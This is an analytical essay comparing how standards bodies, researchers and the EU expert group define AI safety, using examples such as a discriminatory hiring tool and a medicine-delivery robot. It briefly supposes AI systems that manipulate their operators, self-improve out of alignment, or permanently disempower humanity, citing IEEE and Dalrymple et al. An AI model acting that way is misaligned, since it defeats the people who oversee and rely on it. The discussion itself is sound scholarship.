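- Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Despite the name, it is mostly not about slow harm to society.

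This definition does not refer to designers' intentions or exclude any type of harm, so a system that works as intended can be a safety problem. But the emphasis makes the hiring tool a low priority, because its harm is common and moderate. Hendrycks and colleagues also focus on cases where more capable systems can be expected to be less safe.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define the AI safety problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as ensuring that AI systems reliably avoid harmful or dangerous behaviour, including when the systems are more intelligent than humans. They begin with the concern that such systems could threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Their reasons are that people find it hard to specify what they want, that a system may fail to adopt even a well-specified goal, and that greater intelligence is a large advantage in a conflict. They also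 discuss disinformation and unfair decisions, which they argue raise similar technical challenges.

Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future, would not have to injure anyone or damage anything, so it could happen without causing harm as Guide 51 defines it. This catastrophe would be political, so it does not fit the contrast people sometimes draw between research on catastrophe and research on social harm.

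Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to give quantitative guarantees of safety, ideally as a mathematical proof. Developers would need a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier would then check the system against both. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, preferably after collective deliberation. It might state how many accidents of each size people would tolerate in a year.

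A system that did exactly what its designers intended would fail this check if it exceeded society's limits. But the proof covers only what people put into the specification and the world model. If they left out discrimination, the hiring tool could have a valid certificate while women kept losing interviews. The computer in Leveson's chemical plant also met its specification.

The AI company Anthropic has used "safety" to refer only to catastrophic risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe its 2023 AI Safety Levels, in which level 1, the lowest, is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk. The hiring tool would be at level 1 however much it discriminated. They compare these levels to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but the comparison is loose because an integrity level sets a numerical target for a protective function, whereas Anthropic's levels classify systems by their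 dangerous capabilities.

### Habli's definition, term by term

Habli stays closer to Guide 51. He defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and explains each term.

Two features of AI make established safety practice hard to apply. Habli calls the first under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and the concrete requirements they give its developers. The robot in Amodei's example knocks over the vase because of this gap. The second is opacity, which means that people often cannot explain how a model arrives at its output.

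"Use" covers the technical, physical and social setting, such as a hospital that relies too heavily on software because it is short of staff. "Caused" includes direct causes, as when software steers a car, and indirect ones, as when it advises a doctor who makes the final decision. Causes can also arise early in the supply chain. For example, a chatbot's unsafe advice about medication might come from marketing material in its training data.

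Developers can almost never be certain of the "freedom" from unacceptable risk in Habli's definition, so he says they should state how confident they are and give their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Varshney instead makes uncertainty part of the definition of safety, so he would call program B less safe, whereas Habli would be less confident that it is safe.

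Habli describes how a machine-learning failure can lead to harm through a chain of events that gets past technical, human and social lines of defence. One of his hazards is a car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. To extend his example, the car might then keep its speed, enter a bend too fast and hit a cyclist. A second sensor that caught the mistake, a driver who braked, or a ban on using the system in fog could each have prevented the collision.

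Habli's definition does not require a failure, although this chain begins with one. Harm "caused by the use of AI" can come from a system that does what its designers intended. If someone meant the harm maliciously, it is a security matter. Habli also recognises harm that is intended but justified, such as a surgeon's incision.

Habli has become more guarded about social harm without changing his definition. In March 2024, he wrote that AI failures could cause physical, psychological and social harm, and that AI safety should be "expansive" enough to cover everything from social bias to physical accidents. In the version published in 2025, he drops the call for an expansive concept and calls discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions significant whether they belong to AI safety or to responsible AI more broadly. His twelve-word definition fits both positions because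 it does not specify what counts as harm.

In the 2025 version, Habli also wants the benefits and remaining risks of a system to be shared equitably among the people it affects. A self-driving car that endangered wheelchair users more than other people could fail this test even if it injured very few people overall. The hiring tool would probably fail too, since women get less of the benefit. But this is a wider ethical test that includes safety as one part, so a system can fail it without being unsafe.

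### Systems that work as intended

Institutional definitions differ on whether a system can be unsafe when it does what its designers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe system as one that is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Its glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Together, these definitions seem to make a system safe whenever it does what both the developer and the user intended and nobody misuses it. The hiring tool would be safe unless its developer or the company had intended equal treatment.

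The same report nevertheless has a section on systemic risks, which arise when AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or society. Its examples include job losses from automation and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI, neither of which requires misuse or a malfunction. Perhaps Bengio and colleagues meant to define the safety of a single system and treat the effects of widespread use separately.

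The definition of safety in the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was less restrictive, giving misuse and malfunctions only as examples. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes this definition and criticises it for focusing on model outputs. The first edition also listed social disruption and environmental damage among the harms that a hazard could cause, whereas the 2026 glossary lists only loss of life and injury. The 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, environmental impacts or copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to focus on emerging risks and complement the work of other bodies, such as a UN scientific panel. They do not argue that bias is unrelated to safety.

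Stanford HAI describes AI safety as ensuring that systems behave reliably and don't cause harm, even when widely deployed. This definition could cover harm from a system that works as intended, but such harm does not fit easily under accidents, misuse or loss of control. The institute also wants AI to match human intentions and societal values. It does not explain what should happen when the two conflict, as they do if the company knowingly keeps its hiring tool.

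*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) covers social harm by including institutions among the things that AI can harm, but it limits safety to unintended outcomes. Its definition would cover the harm from a chatbot that gave voters the wrong election date by mistake, but not the same harm from one that a campaign had built to mislead them.

The broadest definition comes from the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), argue that definitions based on accidents or alignment miss the broader meaning that safety has in fields such as healthcare and energy. They propose defining safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment resulting from a system's outcomes". This covers both intended and unintended outcomes but leaves out damage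 to property, which Guide 51 includes.

Taken literally, a definition of safety as "absence of harm" would make every effective weapon and every car unsafe. François and colleagues therefore require an intended use and a threshold of acceptable risk for each sector, since people accept different harms in education and in healthcare. They also want the threshold to reflect everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. A large car may appeal to its buyers but endanger other road users, so whether it is safe depends on whom the standard protects. François and colleagues add that it is not obvious whether air pollution should count as a car safety issue.

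## Well-being and human rights in the IEEE's ethics work

The IEEE's work on AI covers discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health, but it mostly treats them as human rights and well-being issues and rarely calls them safety problems. Its documents differ in authority, so a statement in one of them is not necessarily the IEEE's own view.

### Volunteers' advice and balloted standards

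More than a thousand experts worked on the 2019 edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*. They say their views "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of the IEEE, but the governors of its standards arm, which runs the Initiative, endorsed the book and offered it as guidance to businesses, governments and the public.

A numbered IEEE standard, by contrast, has to pass a ballot. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard on ethical concerns in system design, went through three ballots, and its working group replied to over a thousand comments, according to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*. Even so, the IEEE does not check the soundness of the judgments in its standards, as ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) explain in the edition that ISO and IEC adopted. They also print the IEEE's usual notice that its standards do not guarantee "safety, security, health,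 or environmental protection". ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts damage to health and the environment as harm, so "safety" seems to have a narrower meaning in this notice than in Guide 51.

### Eight principles and seven mentions of safety

The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* has eight general principles for "autonomous and intelligent systems", a term the Initiative prefers because it finds "AI" vague:

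- Human rights: systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
- Well-being: creators should treat increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
- Data agency: people should be able to access their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.
- Effectiveness: creators and operators should provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose.
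- Transparency: it should always be possible to discover the basis of a decision.
- Accountability: a system should provide an unambiguous rationale for its decisions.
- Awareness of misuse: creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks.
- Competence: creators should specify the skill needed for "safe and effective operation", and operators should have it.

Safety is not one of the eight principles, although the competence principle mentions safe operation. The chapter that explains them uses "safe" or "safety" under every principle except accountability, but the meaning varies.

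| Principle | How the Initiative uses the word | Probable sense |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Society must assure the "safety and security" of systems so that they benefit people. | Broad, close to "trustworthy" |
| Well-being | A system can be "legal, profitable, and safe" without contributing to well-being. | Narrow |
| Data agency | The safety of people's data is out of their control. | Data security |
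| Effectiveness | "Safety certifiers" should be able to see the results of measurements. | Conventional product safety |
| Transparency | Medical diagnosis systems and car autopilots are "safety-critical". | Mainly physical injury |
| Awareness of misuse | Police officers could teach "safe use" in workshops, as they give public safety lectures in schools. | Protection from misuse and accidents |
| Competence | Operators need the skill to use a system safely and should know when to overrule it. | Careful, correct operation |

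Right after its entry for well-being, the Initiative warns that well-intentioned technologies can have "dramatic negative consequences on people's mental health". A system could therefore damage someone's mental health and still be "safe" in the Initiative's sense. This sense, too, is narrower than Guide 51's, which can cover mental illness.

The sentence under human rights, by contrast, can be read as using "safety" in a broader sense, because the recommendations that follow it concern dignity and privacy. But a single loosely worded sentence is weak evidence that the IEEE has widened the meaning of safety. Elsewhere, the book lists safety, human rights, privacy and cybersecurity as separate things for public policy to protect. It also includes occupational safety, profit and gross domestic product among the common measures of success that miss much of well-being.

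The Initiative has a broad concept of harm, ranging from injury to one person to "systemic damage". It also holds that systems should not cause harm by amplifying or dampening people's emotions. Like NIST, it lists many harms but fairly few safety problems.

### The glossary's entry for safety

Some of this inconsistency may come from the lack of a shared definition. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) collects definitions to help the Initiative's committees use terms consistently. Each term has five columns for definitions: ordinary language, computing, engineering, government and social science, and ethics and philosophy.

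Their ordinary-language definition of safety is "Prevention of accidents". For computing, they quote Amodei and colleagues' definition of accidents. For engineering, they use the State of Michigan's description of a safety engineer's job, which ranges from inspecting machines to deciding where to put fire extinguishers. The other two columns contain only the words "We welcome recommendations!"

Philosophers and officials may still have a concept of safety despite these gaps. Jordan and colleagues searched journals for frequently cited or broad definitions, and many other terms have gaps too. They also present the definitions as optional and open to discussion. Still, a committee member who looked up "safety" in 2017 would have found accidents and workplace hazards, with no mention of discrimination or damage to democracy. "Risk" has an entry in every column, including five senses under ethics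 and philosophy.

### The chapter that the first edition left out

The drafts of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* also discussed accidents, in a chapter that was not in the first edition. It was the fourth of eight chapters in the first public draft (2016) and covered the safety and beneficence of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning highly capable future systems, including some that would be much smarter than people.

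The Initiative warned in this chapter that a small defect could have very large effects in a capable enough system, and that safety might be hard to add later. It compared this risk to a problem with the programming language C, whose developers chose a memory-saving way to mark where a piece of text ends. That choice left programs open to a type of attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later.

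The Initiative recommended making potentially dangerous systems "safe by design", meaning that they would need no extra precautions if everything went as planned. A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions prevent it from acting on that incentive. The Initiative still recommended restrictions and monitoring, but as a backup. Guide 51 also gives safe design priority over guards.

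A second draft in December 2017 revised the eight original sections and added five new ones. The 2019 edition left out the chapters on superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality. The IEEE Global Initiative cited "timing reasons" and said the chapters could still appear once they had passed review.

This explanation is plausible, since it would account for three chapters on different subjects. But the reviewers also considered whether each chapter was mature and consistent with IEEE policy, and whether the IEEE could remain neutral in areas where it might later become active. Disagreement on any of these points could have caused the delays. Either way, the omission is poor evidence that the IEEE's engineers moved from catastrophe to well-being, because well-being was already in the subtitle of the 2016 draft. That draft also called for reviewers to consider "both traditional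 health and safety issues, and ethical considerations", so it already treated safety and ethics as separate subjects.

### Well-being as a measure of success

The introduction to the 2019 edition calls for systems to be beneficial "beyond simply reaching functional goals and addressing technical problems". A functional goal is what a system is supposed to achieve. The hiring tool reaches its goal, but the Initiative would also ask whether the ranking respects women's rights and makes people better off.

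This sentence is about benefit and does not redefine safety as preventing social harm instead of errors. Safety engineers already looked beyond functional goals. The 2019 wording is almost the same as the 2016 draft's, but adds a reference to the environment.

The Initiative criticises developers for often judging success only by economic growth, productivity and the absence of unintended harm. It prefers measures of well-being, and bases its concept of well-being on guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These guidelines cover subjective well-being, which includes how satisfied people are with their lives. The Initiative would combine this with social and economic measures of quality of life.

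A safety requirement limits how much harm a system may do, whereas a well-being criterion asks for an improvement. A harmless but useless app could meet the first and fail the second. The reverse is also possible. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. For 990 of them it rises by 0.2 points, and for the other ten it falls by 5 points. The average change is:

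(990 × 0.2 − 10 × 5) / 1,000 = +0.148

If average well-being improves but ten people are much worse off, a safety engineer would want to know what happened to them. Well-being therefore cannot replace a limit on harm. The Initiative calls well-being "a primary success criterion", not the only one, and lists human rights first, so it does not suggest that well-being should replace such a limit.

### How IEEE 7000 turns values into requirements

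IEEE 7000 gives developers a procedure for finding out what people value and designing a system accordingly. A company could use it, for example, when designing a robot that brings medicine to older people who live alone and lets relatives check on them through its camera.

The company's team starts by working out where people will use the robot and whom it will affect. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. A second group, who talked to customers in the shop instead of reading the list, found that helpfulness was the most important value the system could offer and that customers cared less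 about privacy if they got help in return.

The team and the people affected then answer three questions, each based on a theory of ethics:

- What would people gain or lose if many of them used the system? This question comes from utilitarianism. Residents might miss fewer doses, but care services might cut back on visits.
- How would long use affect people's character? This comes from virtue ethics. Relatives might get out of the habit of visiting.
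- Which principles does the team want to preserve in society? This comes from duty ethics. One might be that nobody should film a person undressing without permission.

The team groups the answers under core values such as health, companionship and privacy, and consults the law and philosophical literature for anything people missed. Managers and representatives of the people affected then rank the values. They must consider, among other things, whether the system avoids unnecessary harm and whether the company is using people merely as a means. They must also consider existing ethical guidelines, which makes it harder to rank privacy last only because no one in the discussion raised it.

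The team then turns each value into testable requirements. For privacy, one requirement might be that a resident can turn off the camera by voice within two seconds and still receive medicine. Next, the team looks for threats to the requirement. A stroke might have affected a resident's speech, for example, so the robot also needs a shutter that the resident can close by hand. Some requirements apply to the organisation instead of the machine, such as a minimum of two human visits a week. If a critical value like health is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains.

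The last steps resemble ordinary risk reduction under Guide 51. The main difference is that Guide 51 starts with a fixed list of harms, while a team using IEEE 7000 makes its own list for each product. The team can include loneliness or discrimination without deciding whether these are safety problems. Spiekermann and Winkler count safety, fairness and privacy among the "hygiene factors" and argue that avoiding harm in these ways is not enough to make a system ethical.

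An open list also gives the company wide discretion. If the company does not consult people with speech problems, it may never think of the shutter. The company also ranks the values and sets the test thresholds itself, and ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still tolerate more discrimination than its customers would.

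The evidence that the procedure works is encouraging but limited. Spiekermann and Winkler report that participants in three case studies named 16 to 19 values each on average, that students found 54 ways in which a telemedicine platform might violate values, and that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These results come largely from Spiekermann's own research group, and she was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. They also measure how many harms people identified, not how many developers prevented. In one telemedicine case, the company had already settled its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it.

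### Assessing well-being with IEEE 7010

IEEE 7010, published in 2020, is a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being. Schiff and Ayesh (2020) describe it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. The practice applies throughout a system's life, so a company should keep checking for effects that nobody predicted during design.

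*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) outlines the process. Developers and the people affected first identify possible effects, then choose indicators for them. The developers collect data, use it to improve the system, and repeat the process at intervals. For the care robot, they could ask residents every few months how lonely they feel and how often relatives visit. If loneliness increased, they would have to find out whether the robot was the cause, perhaps by comparing its users with similar people who don't have one.

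Havrda and Rakova observe that safety "is not well defined in different contexts". They suggest adding an indicator of community safety, meaning that people can go about daily life without fear or risk of injury. A maker of self-driving cars could use it to measure how safe people feel. This would detect a psychological harm that crash statistics miss, but people can misjudge how safe a car is. They might trust a dangerous car because it has not yet crashed, or fear one that rarely crashes.

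### Failing safely with IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is much closer to traditional safety engineering. It covers fail-safe mechanisms, which limit the harm when a system fails. Its scope includes tests that rate how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, and guidance on improving systems that score poorly.

If the care robot's camera fails as the robot approaches the stairs, it should detect the fault and stop before it falls on someone. But stopping may not be safe if the resident's medicine is locked in its drawer. Unlocking the drawer would solve this for most residents, but someone with dementia might take a double dose. The robot may have to keep the drawer locked and call a carer, which works only if one is available. Designers need to know about the resident and the care service to choose a safe state, so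 the work done under IEEE 7000 would help here too.

The two standards would probably catch different problems:

| Problem | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7009 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera fails and the robot approaches the stairs. | Only if the team lists this as a threat to health | Yes |
| The robot works, but relatives visit less often. | Yes, if someone raises it | No, because nothing has failed |
| The robot often misunderstands residents with strong accents. | Yes, if the team consults such residents | Only if the robot can detect that it has misunderstood |

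Like the robot whose owners get fewer visits, the hiring tool causes harm without failing. IEEE 7009 is therefore of little help, but a team using IEEE 7000 might find the problem by talking to women who apply for jobs.

### The standards in 2025 and 2026

IEEE (2024) lists 7009 as an active standard, approved in May 2024 and published that July, seven years after the project began. Wallace, who chairs its working group, notes in an introduction to the standard's evidence base that anyone can read it for free. IEEE 7000 is also active, and researchers have applied its method, which its designers call *value-based engineering*, to newer systems. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) uses the method to study which values matter in a career-counselling chatbot and how the chatbot undermined them.

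In November 2024, the IEEE authorised a follow-on project, P7009.1, on how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026. The project's title begins "Standard for Safety Management", so even within its ethics series, the IEEE uses "safety" for systems that behave abnormally.

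## Robustness and prevention of harm in the European expert group's guidelines

The European expert group included safety in its formal requirements for AI, whereas the IEEE's volunteers left it out of their eight principles. The expert group's separate principle on preventing harm covers social, cultural and political harm, but the group didn't mention these in the safety requirement, so it is unclear whether it considered social harm a safety problem.

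The group had 52 members from civil society, academia and industry. They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the guidelines. The guidelines express only the group's views, not the Commission's, and bind nobody. (The EU's AI Act later recalled them as non-binding principles.)

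In the final text, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. To be ethical, it has to follow four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and what it is for. The group then turns these principles into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed choices and supervise the system.
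2. Technical robustness and safety: developers keep the system secure and dependable, and limit unintentional harm.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people know when they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and disabled people can use it.
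6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, other living beings and future generations.
7. Accountability: someone is responsible for the system and its results, and auditors can examine how it works.

### The second requirement

The group wants developers to take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, part of a guide to data protection, reproduces this passage and lists the requirement's four parts. For a hospital program that looks for tumours in scans, they might mean the following:

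- Resilience to attack and security: an outsider cannot make the program overlook tumours by tampering with its software or training data.
- Fallback plan and general safety: if the program runs into trouble, it switches to a simpler procedure based on fixed rules, or waits for a human operator. It also does its job without harming anyone.
- Accuracy: the program classifies scans correctly.
- Reliability and reproducibility: the program works across the range of scans it will receive, and independent evaluators can confirm its results.

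The harm is "unintentional" only on the developer's part. An attacker who tampers with the program means to do harm, and the group described hacking in its draft as an important case of intentional harm. The requirement therefore covers some harm that Amodei and colleagues treated separately from accidents and that Habli assigns to security.

The group also wants systems to prevent "unacceptable harm". This resembles the "tolerable risk" of Guide 51, but "unacceptable" describes the harm instead of the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a patient may be a tolerable risk, even though almost everyone would call the death unacceptable. Read literally, the group's wording would require a hospital to prevent that death, whatever that took. The group probably did not mean this, because it also wants safety measures to depend on the size of the risk. Like ISO and IEC, it gives no figure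 for what is acceptable.

The passage ends by calling for protection of people's "physical and mental integrity". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the group bases its principles, protects both. Mental integrity could cover some manipulation that doesn't make anyone ill, which would extend the requirement beyond Guide 51's damage to health. But the requirement still concerns individual people, not institutions or cultures.

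The hiring tool would meet most of this requirement. It does what the company intended, nobody has attacked it, and it gives the same applicant the same score every time. It may fail on accuracy, because it is probably wrong about many women's ability. A company applying this requirement could find the problem, but only if it tested the tool against something other than the tool's specification.

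### The principle and its two footnotes

Under the principle of prevention of harm, AI systems should not cause or worsen harm, or otherwise affect people adversely. According to footnote 29, harms can be individual or collective, and "can include intangible harm to social, cultural and political environments". Footnote 30 extends the adverse effects to the way of life of individuals and social groups, with cultural harm as an example.

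The group gives no example of cultural harm, but one might involve a voice assistant that understands only a country's majority language. Families who speak a minority language at home switch to the majority language to use the assistant, and after some years their children rarely speak the minority language. The assistant has worked correctly throughout. This would not count as harm under Guide 51, but the expert group could count the decline of the language as harm.

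The footnotes extend the list of harms but include no test for telling harm from change, so it is harder to decide what does not count as harm. Almost any popular technology changes how people live. A politician who loses votes because an opponent used AI to write better speeches, for example, might complain of damage to the political environment.

The hiring tool is a much clearer case under the principle of prevention of harm than under the second requirement. The group wants developers to pay particular attention to people with less power or information, such as employees in relation to their employers. Job applicants are in a similar and often weaker position.

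### Where each kind of harm goes

Some of the seven requirements cover more of these harms than others. The table combines the 2019 guidelines with the more detailed headings and questions that the group published in 2020.

| Harm | Requirement that covers it most directly |
|---|---|
| Physical injury | Technical robustness and safety |
| Psychological harm | Technical robustness and safety, for mental integrity; human agency and oversight, for addiction and manipulation |
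| Misuse of personal data | Privacy and data governance |
| Discrimination and exclusion | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Damage to democracy | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Loss of work or skills | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Environmental damage | Societal and environmental well-being; technical robustness and safety |
| Cultural harm | No requirement by name, but societal and environmental well-being is the closest |

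The table omits transparency and accountability because they do not correspond to any one kind of harm. They help people discover, explain and obtain redress for any kind of harm.

Unlike the other harms, cultural harm appears in both of the group's footnotes but in none of the headings under the seven requirements. The sixth requirement has parts on sustainability, on social impact, and on society and democracy. A developer who worked only from the requirements could easily check for effects on elections but overlook effects on a minority language.

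### Part of safety or a companion to it

The text reasonably supports the view that the group made social harm part of safety. The statement that AI systems and their surroundings must be "safe and secure" appears within the principle of prevention of harm, shortly after the word "harm", which footnote 29 defines broadly. If a safe system is one that does not cause harm in this sense, then a system that damages a country's political life is unsafe. The group also calls technical robustness "closely linked" to the principle. The second requirement refers to "harm" without listing kinds of harm, and lawyers would normally read it in the same broad sense because they assume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a document.

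But if "harm" had its broadest meaning in the second requirement, large parts of the fifth and sixth would be unnecessary, since a safe system would already be free of unacceptable discrimination and damage to democracy. Where the group specifies what the second requirement protects, it mentions physical and mental integrity, living beings and the environment, but not equality or institutions.

The link to the principle of prevention of harm does not prove much either, because the group links other requirements to it too. It connects privacy closely with prevention of harm, and it bases societal and environmental well-being on both that principle and fairness. At least three requirements thus draw on prevention of harm, but only one has safety in its name. On balance, the text better supports the companion reading. The group wants developers to prevent social harm, but mostly under headings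 other than safety.

However, the group's choice of words is only limited evidence of what it meant by "safe". When its members published their assessment list in 2020, they said they supported its broad direction but did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. If they wrote the guidelines in the same spirit, they may have used "safe" broadly on one page and narrowly on another without noticing. *Ethically Aligned Design* appears to contain the same unintended inconsistency.

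Whether discrimination is a safety problem makes little difference to a company that follows all seven requirements, because the hiring tool fails the fifth either way. It matters more if the company divides the work among teams. A safety team responsible only for the second requirement might approve the tool, and if nobody is responsible for the fifth, women will keep losing interviews.

### What changed between December 2018 and April 2019

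The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) says that trustworthy AI needs an ethical purpose and technical robustness, because even with good intentions "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". The final version, completed less than four months later, requires AI to be robust from both a technical and a social perspective and omits the reference to technological mastery. This revision could be cited as evidence that the meaning of safety has shifted.

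| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust from a technical and social perspective |
| Harms under the principle | Physical, psychological, financial or social | Individual or collective, including harm to social, cultural and political environments |
| Number of requirements | Ten | Seven |
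| Place of safety | A requirement of its own, next to robustness | Combined with technical robustness |
| What the safety requirement protects | Users' physical integrity, resources and the environment | Physical and mental integrity, living beings and the environment |
| A requirement on society as a whole | None | Societal and environmental well-being |

The change of wording does show that the group stopped attributing unintentional harm only to poor technical skill. A system built by competent engineers can still do harm because of where and how people use it. For example, a hospital might buy the tumour program to assist its radiologists and then, when several of them leave, start relying on it alone. Patients would be in more danger even though the program works as well as before. Safety engineers already knew about such cases, including Leveson's chemical plant.

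The phrase "social perspective" more likely refers to the setting in which people use a system than to social harm. The European Commission summarises it that way, describing AI that is robust from a technical perspective "while taking into account its social environment". The social environment can cause physical harm, as it does in the hospital. On the grid in the first section, the revision moves mainly down, towards harm without a malfunction, rather than right, towards social harm.

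Before the final guidelines appeared in 2019, the draft's principle "Do no harm" already covered social harm, threats to the democratic process, and ideological polarisation. The draft also connected social harm with technical failure. It warned that results which nobody can reproduce may lead to unintended discrimination, and that tampering with data can cause discrimination as well as physical harm. The footnotes in the final version extended this principle by adding harm to culture and stating more clearly that harm can be collective.

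A smaller change to the safety requirement is better evidence that the group widened its concept of safety. The draft defines safety as a system working as it should "without harming users (human physical integrity), resources or the environment". Read literally, this leaves out a cyclist who crashes into the back of a delivery vehicle, because the cyclist is not using the vehicle. The final wording covers all living beings, including the cyclist, and its reference to mental integrity adds some psychological harm. Neither extension makes discrimination or damage to elections a safety matter.

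In the same revision, the group added its first requirement on society as a whole. It put social harms under this new heading, though it was also rewriting the safety requirement and could have put them there if it had wanted to redefine safety as the prevention of social harm. This seems to me the most informative difference between the two versions, and it supports the companion reading.

The differences between the draft and final guidelines are weak evidence of a historical trend, because the same 52 people wrote both versions and had hundreds of comments to answer in between. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's summary from the week of publication, describes the final text as keeping many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined framework.

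The draft also placed catastrophic risk outside the safety requirement, in a passage on "longer-term concerns" that the expert group's members found highly controversial and could not agree on. The group discussed AI that repeatedly improves itself, and noted that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues put this sort of danger at the centre of AI safety, while the expert group treated it as a speculative concern that might be very unlikely, though the harm could be very high.

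### Safety as a list of questions

In July 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems. It replaces an earlier list in the guidelines. Companies and other organisations tried out the earlier list between June and December 2019, and the group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews.

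Before starting the list, an organisation should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. One of the first questions is whether the system might discriminate on grounds such as sex, race or disability. The company with the hiring tool would therefore consider discrimination before it reached the questions about safety.

Under "General Safety", the expert group has developers answer questions such as these:

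- Have they defined the risks, and ways to measure them, for each specific use?
- Have they identified possible threats, including design faults, technical faults and threats from the surroundings, and what could follow from them?
- Have they considered misuse and malicious use?
- Have they ranked the possible consequences by how critical they are, for example for "human integrity"?
- Have they planned for faults, perhaps with a second system running in parallel?
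- Do they have a way to tell when the system has changed enough to need a new review?

Most of this would be familiar to an engineer who uses Guide 51 or IEC 61508. Each question suits some problems better than others. A parallel system helps if the delivery vehicle's main computer crashes, but not if both computers follow the same instruction to brake for plastic bags. Developers would have to find that problem through the questions about design faults and risks in specific uses.

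The list has no pass mark. Developers can answer that they have defined levels of risk without showing that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The introduction to the second requirement also no longer mentions "unacceptable harm". It now calls for minimising unintentional harm and preventing it "where possible". On the list's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group explains that it responded to feedback by limiting adjectives that are open to interpretation, which may have included "unacceptable". If so, the group removed the threshold to avoid an ambiguous word, whereas ISO and IEC keep a threshold in Guide 51 without putting a figure on it.

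One question under security comes close to making social harm a safety issue. Developers consider whether faults, outages, attacks or misuse could cause a system to have damaging effects, "e.g. to human or societal safety". The expert group does not explain "societal safety", but the term could well cover the harm done by the benefits program that rejects every application in one minority language after a botched update. The question fits the hiring tool less well, because nothing has broken and nobody is misusing the tool, unless the company regards its choice of ranking criterion as a design fault.

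Elsewhere, the list keeps social and psychological effects apart from safety. It puts questions about attachment to a chatbot, addiction and manipulation under human agency, and questions about jobs, skills and democracy under societal and environmental well-being. This separation may partly reflect a wish for a shorter list, since the group also tried to remove overlapping questions after the trial. Even so, a phrase in one example is weak evidence that the group had come to include social harm in safety.

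### The European Group on Ethics in 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a separate body from the expert group, gives the Commission independent advice on ethics. It issued a statement on AI in March 2018, before the expert group began its work, and TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described that statement as the cornerstone of the guidelines to come.

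On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement. The subtitle of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, "Governing for safety, security and human agency", presents human agency as something to protect alongside safety. The expert group also separated the two in 2019, making human agency its first requirement and safety part of its second.

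The advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Their abstract does not define either word, but the measures they recommend give some idea of what they mean. These are continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reports, and learning from failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Such methods suit distinct events better than social harm that develops slowly.

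The abstract lists fundamental rights and democratic accountability as further things to safeguard. This again fits the companion reading, although the advisers also mention "individual and systemic risks" without classing them under safety or anything else.

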